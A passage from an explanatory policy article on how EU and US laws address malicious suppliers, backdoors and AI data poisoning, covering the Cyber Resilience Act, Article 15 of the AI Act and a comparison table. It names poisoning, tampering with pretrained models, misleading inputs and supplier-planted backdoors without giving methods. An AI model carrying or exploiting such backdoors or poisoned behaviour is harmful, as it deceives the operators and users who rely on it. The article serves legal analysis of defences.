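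From then on, makers must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must distribute updates securely and, where appropriate, install them automatically unless the owner opts out or postpones them. Security updates should also come separately from new features where technically possible. An owner who distrusts a maker's new features could then refuse them and still get security updates, although the maker would decide which changes to label as security updates.

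The act is strongest against intruders and outsiders who exploit ordinary flaws. In a case like DoFun's, prompt reports might have helped customers if an intruder had taken over the updater. But a malicious supplier is unlikely to report its own backdoor. Authorities can act against the product once somebody finds the backdoor, but makers assess most ordinary products themselves before selling them. The act doesn't mention poisoned training data, though its general duty to protect data from manipulation may cover some cases.

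Cars and buses are outside the act because the UN vehicle rules already cover them. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the act can still apply to components that companies sell separately, unless they are spare parts. It would probably apply to a car screen like DoFun's that an owner buys as an accessory.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly covers poisoning. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against data poisoning, against tampering with ready-made models used in training, and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Systems that keep learning after the sale must also limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort what they learn next.

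The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must guard against outsiders who show a camera a misleading sign, participants who send in poisoned data, intruders who alter the model, and dishonest companies that supply training data or a base model. This part of Article 15 describes attacks by third parties, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that the provider plants itself. Most phone keyboards and thermostats aren't high-risk systems, so the article doesn't apply to them.

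These requirements apply to vehicles only through the rules for approving new models, and only where the AI is a safety component. The NIS Cooperation Group gave 2 August 2027 as the date for full implementation. That date is uncertain because the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk requirements, until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

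| Law | Whom it binds | From when | Attackers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule | Importers and makers of passenger cars | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware | Malicious suppliers with links to China or Russia |
| US drone and router restrictions | Companies that want to sell new foreign-made models | December 2025 for drones, March 2026 for routers | Malicious foreign suppliers, in new models only |
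| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of most connected products except vehicles | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | Mainly intruders, and outsiders who exploit flaws |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | August 2027 for vehicles in the original timetable | Outsiders, participants, intruders, and malicious suppliers other than the provider |

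None of the four would have settled the dispute over Ruter's bus. The bus is too heavy for the US rule and isn't a drone or a router. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out vehicles, and an update to the battery controls needn't involve AI. For now, an operator in Norway or Denmark has to rely on the UN vehicle rules, its own tests and whatever contract terms the maker will accept.
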